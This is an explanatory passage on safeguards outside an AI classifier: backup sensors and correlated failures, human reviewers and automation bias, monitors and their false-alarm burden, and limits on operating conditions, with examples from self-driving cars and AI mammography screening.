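Because these rules concern whole systems, a developer can add protection outside the model. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) reviews earlier research and argues that errors can spread from perception to decisions and then to actions, and that no single defence covers all three. Much of its framework is conceptual, but each common safeguard has a clear way to fail.

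**Second sensors.** A car can compare its camera with radar, which measures distance by radio waves. The benefit depends on whether the two fail together:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If a classifier and its backup each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 cases. If the backup fails in 20% of the cases where the classifier does, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, both fail in 1 of every 500. An attacker can also look for a way to make both fail at once. A second image classifier is a particularly doubtful backup, since a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

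Some tasks have no obvious second sensor. Radar, for example, can't read the number on a speed limit sign. A car can check the number against a stored map, but the map may be out of date or lack a temporary limit. The designer also has to decide what the car does when its sources disagree. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car will miss fewer obstacles but brake for false alarms from both. The sign memory in some commercial cars involves a similar compromise, because it stores fake signs as well as real ones.

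A human reviewer can catch software's errors if they have enough time and don't trust the software too much. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this protection weakens. In automation bias, people accept a system's answer despite evidence against it. In automation complacency, they rely on the system so much that their own skills decline. A driver may also have only a second or two to react to the software's wrong braking decision.

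Software can also determine how much human attention a case receives. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist instead of two read scans with a low risk score. If a mistake or an attack gave a scan showing cancer a low score, the scan would also lose the second radiologist, who might have caught the cancer. Detection rose overall in the trial, which suggests that this risk was worth taking in ordinary use.

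People and software make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's system. The combination found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. It reduced initial readings by 46% but increased readings to settle disagreements by 60%. A hospital that counts on the reduction without staffing for the extra disagreements could weaken the review that the arrangement's safety depends on.

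A separate program, called a monitor, can watch for inputs or answers that look unsafe and withhold the classifier's output. The most common kind rejects inputs unlike the training data. Pacholec and colleagues note that such monitors sometimes discard correct answers and accept wrong ones, and that someone has to choose the rejection threshold. Adversarial examples are hard for these monitors to detect because they differ so little from ordinary inputs. Other monitors try to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which could catch errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

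Even a good monitor can create a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of 10,000 scans, and a monitor flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers. The monitor sends 575 scans to a person, including 495 that the classifier read correctly, and misses 20 errors. A busy reviewer may start to ignore the warnings if about six in seven are false.

A manufacturer can restrict a system to the conditions it was tested in, such as particular scanners, age groups or types of road. This is often the most direct protection against natural shifts in the input, because the system is not used where its error rate is high or unknown. The excluded cases must then be handled another way. Kelly and colleagues found that British screening services would still need a second human reader for scans that the software could not process.

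A limit on a system's use works only if it covers the conditions that affect performance and someone notices when the system is used outside it. A rule that listed approved manufacturers would have let Google's system run on the newer machine, where the recall rate rose by nearly three-quarters. The rule would have seemed reasonable because the system worked about equally well across three manufacturers' machines.
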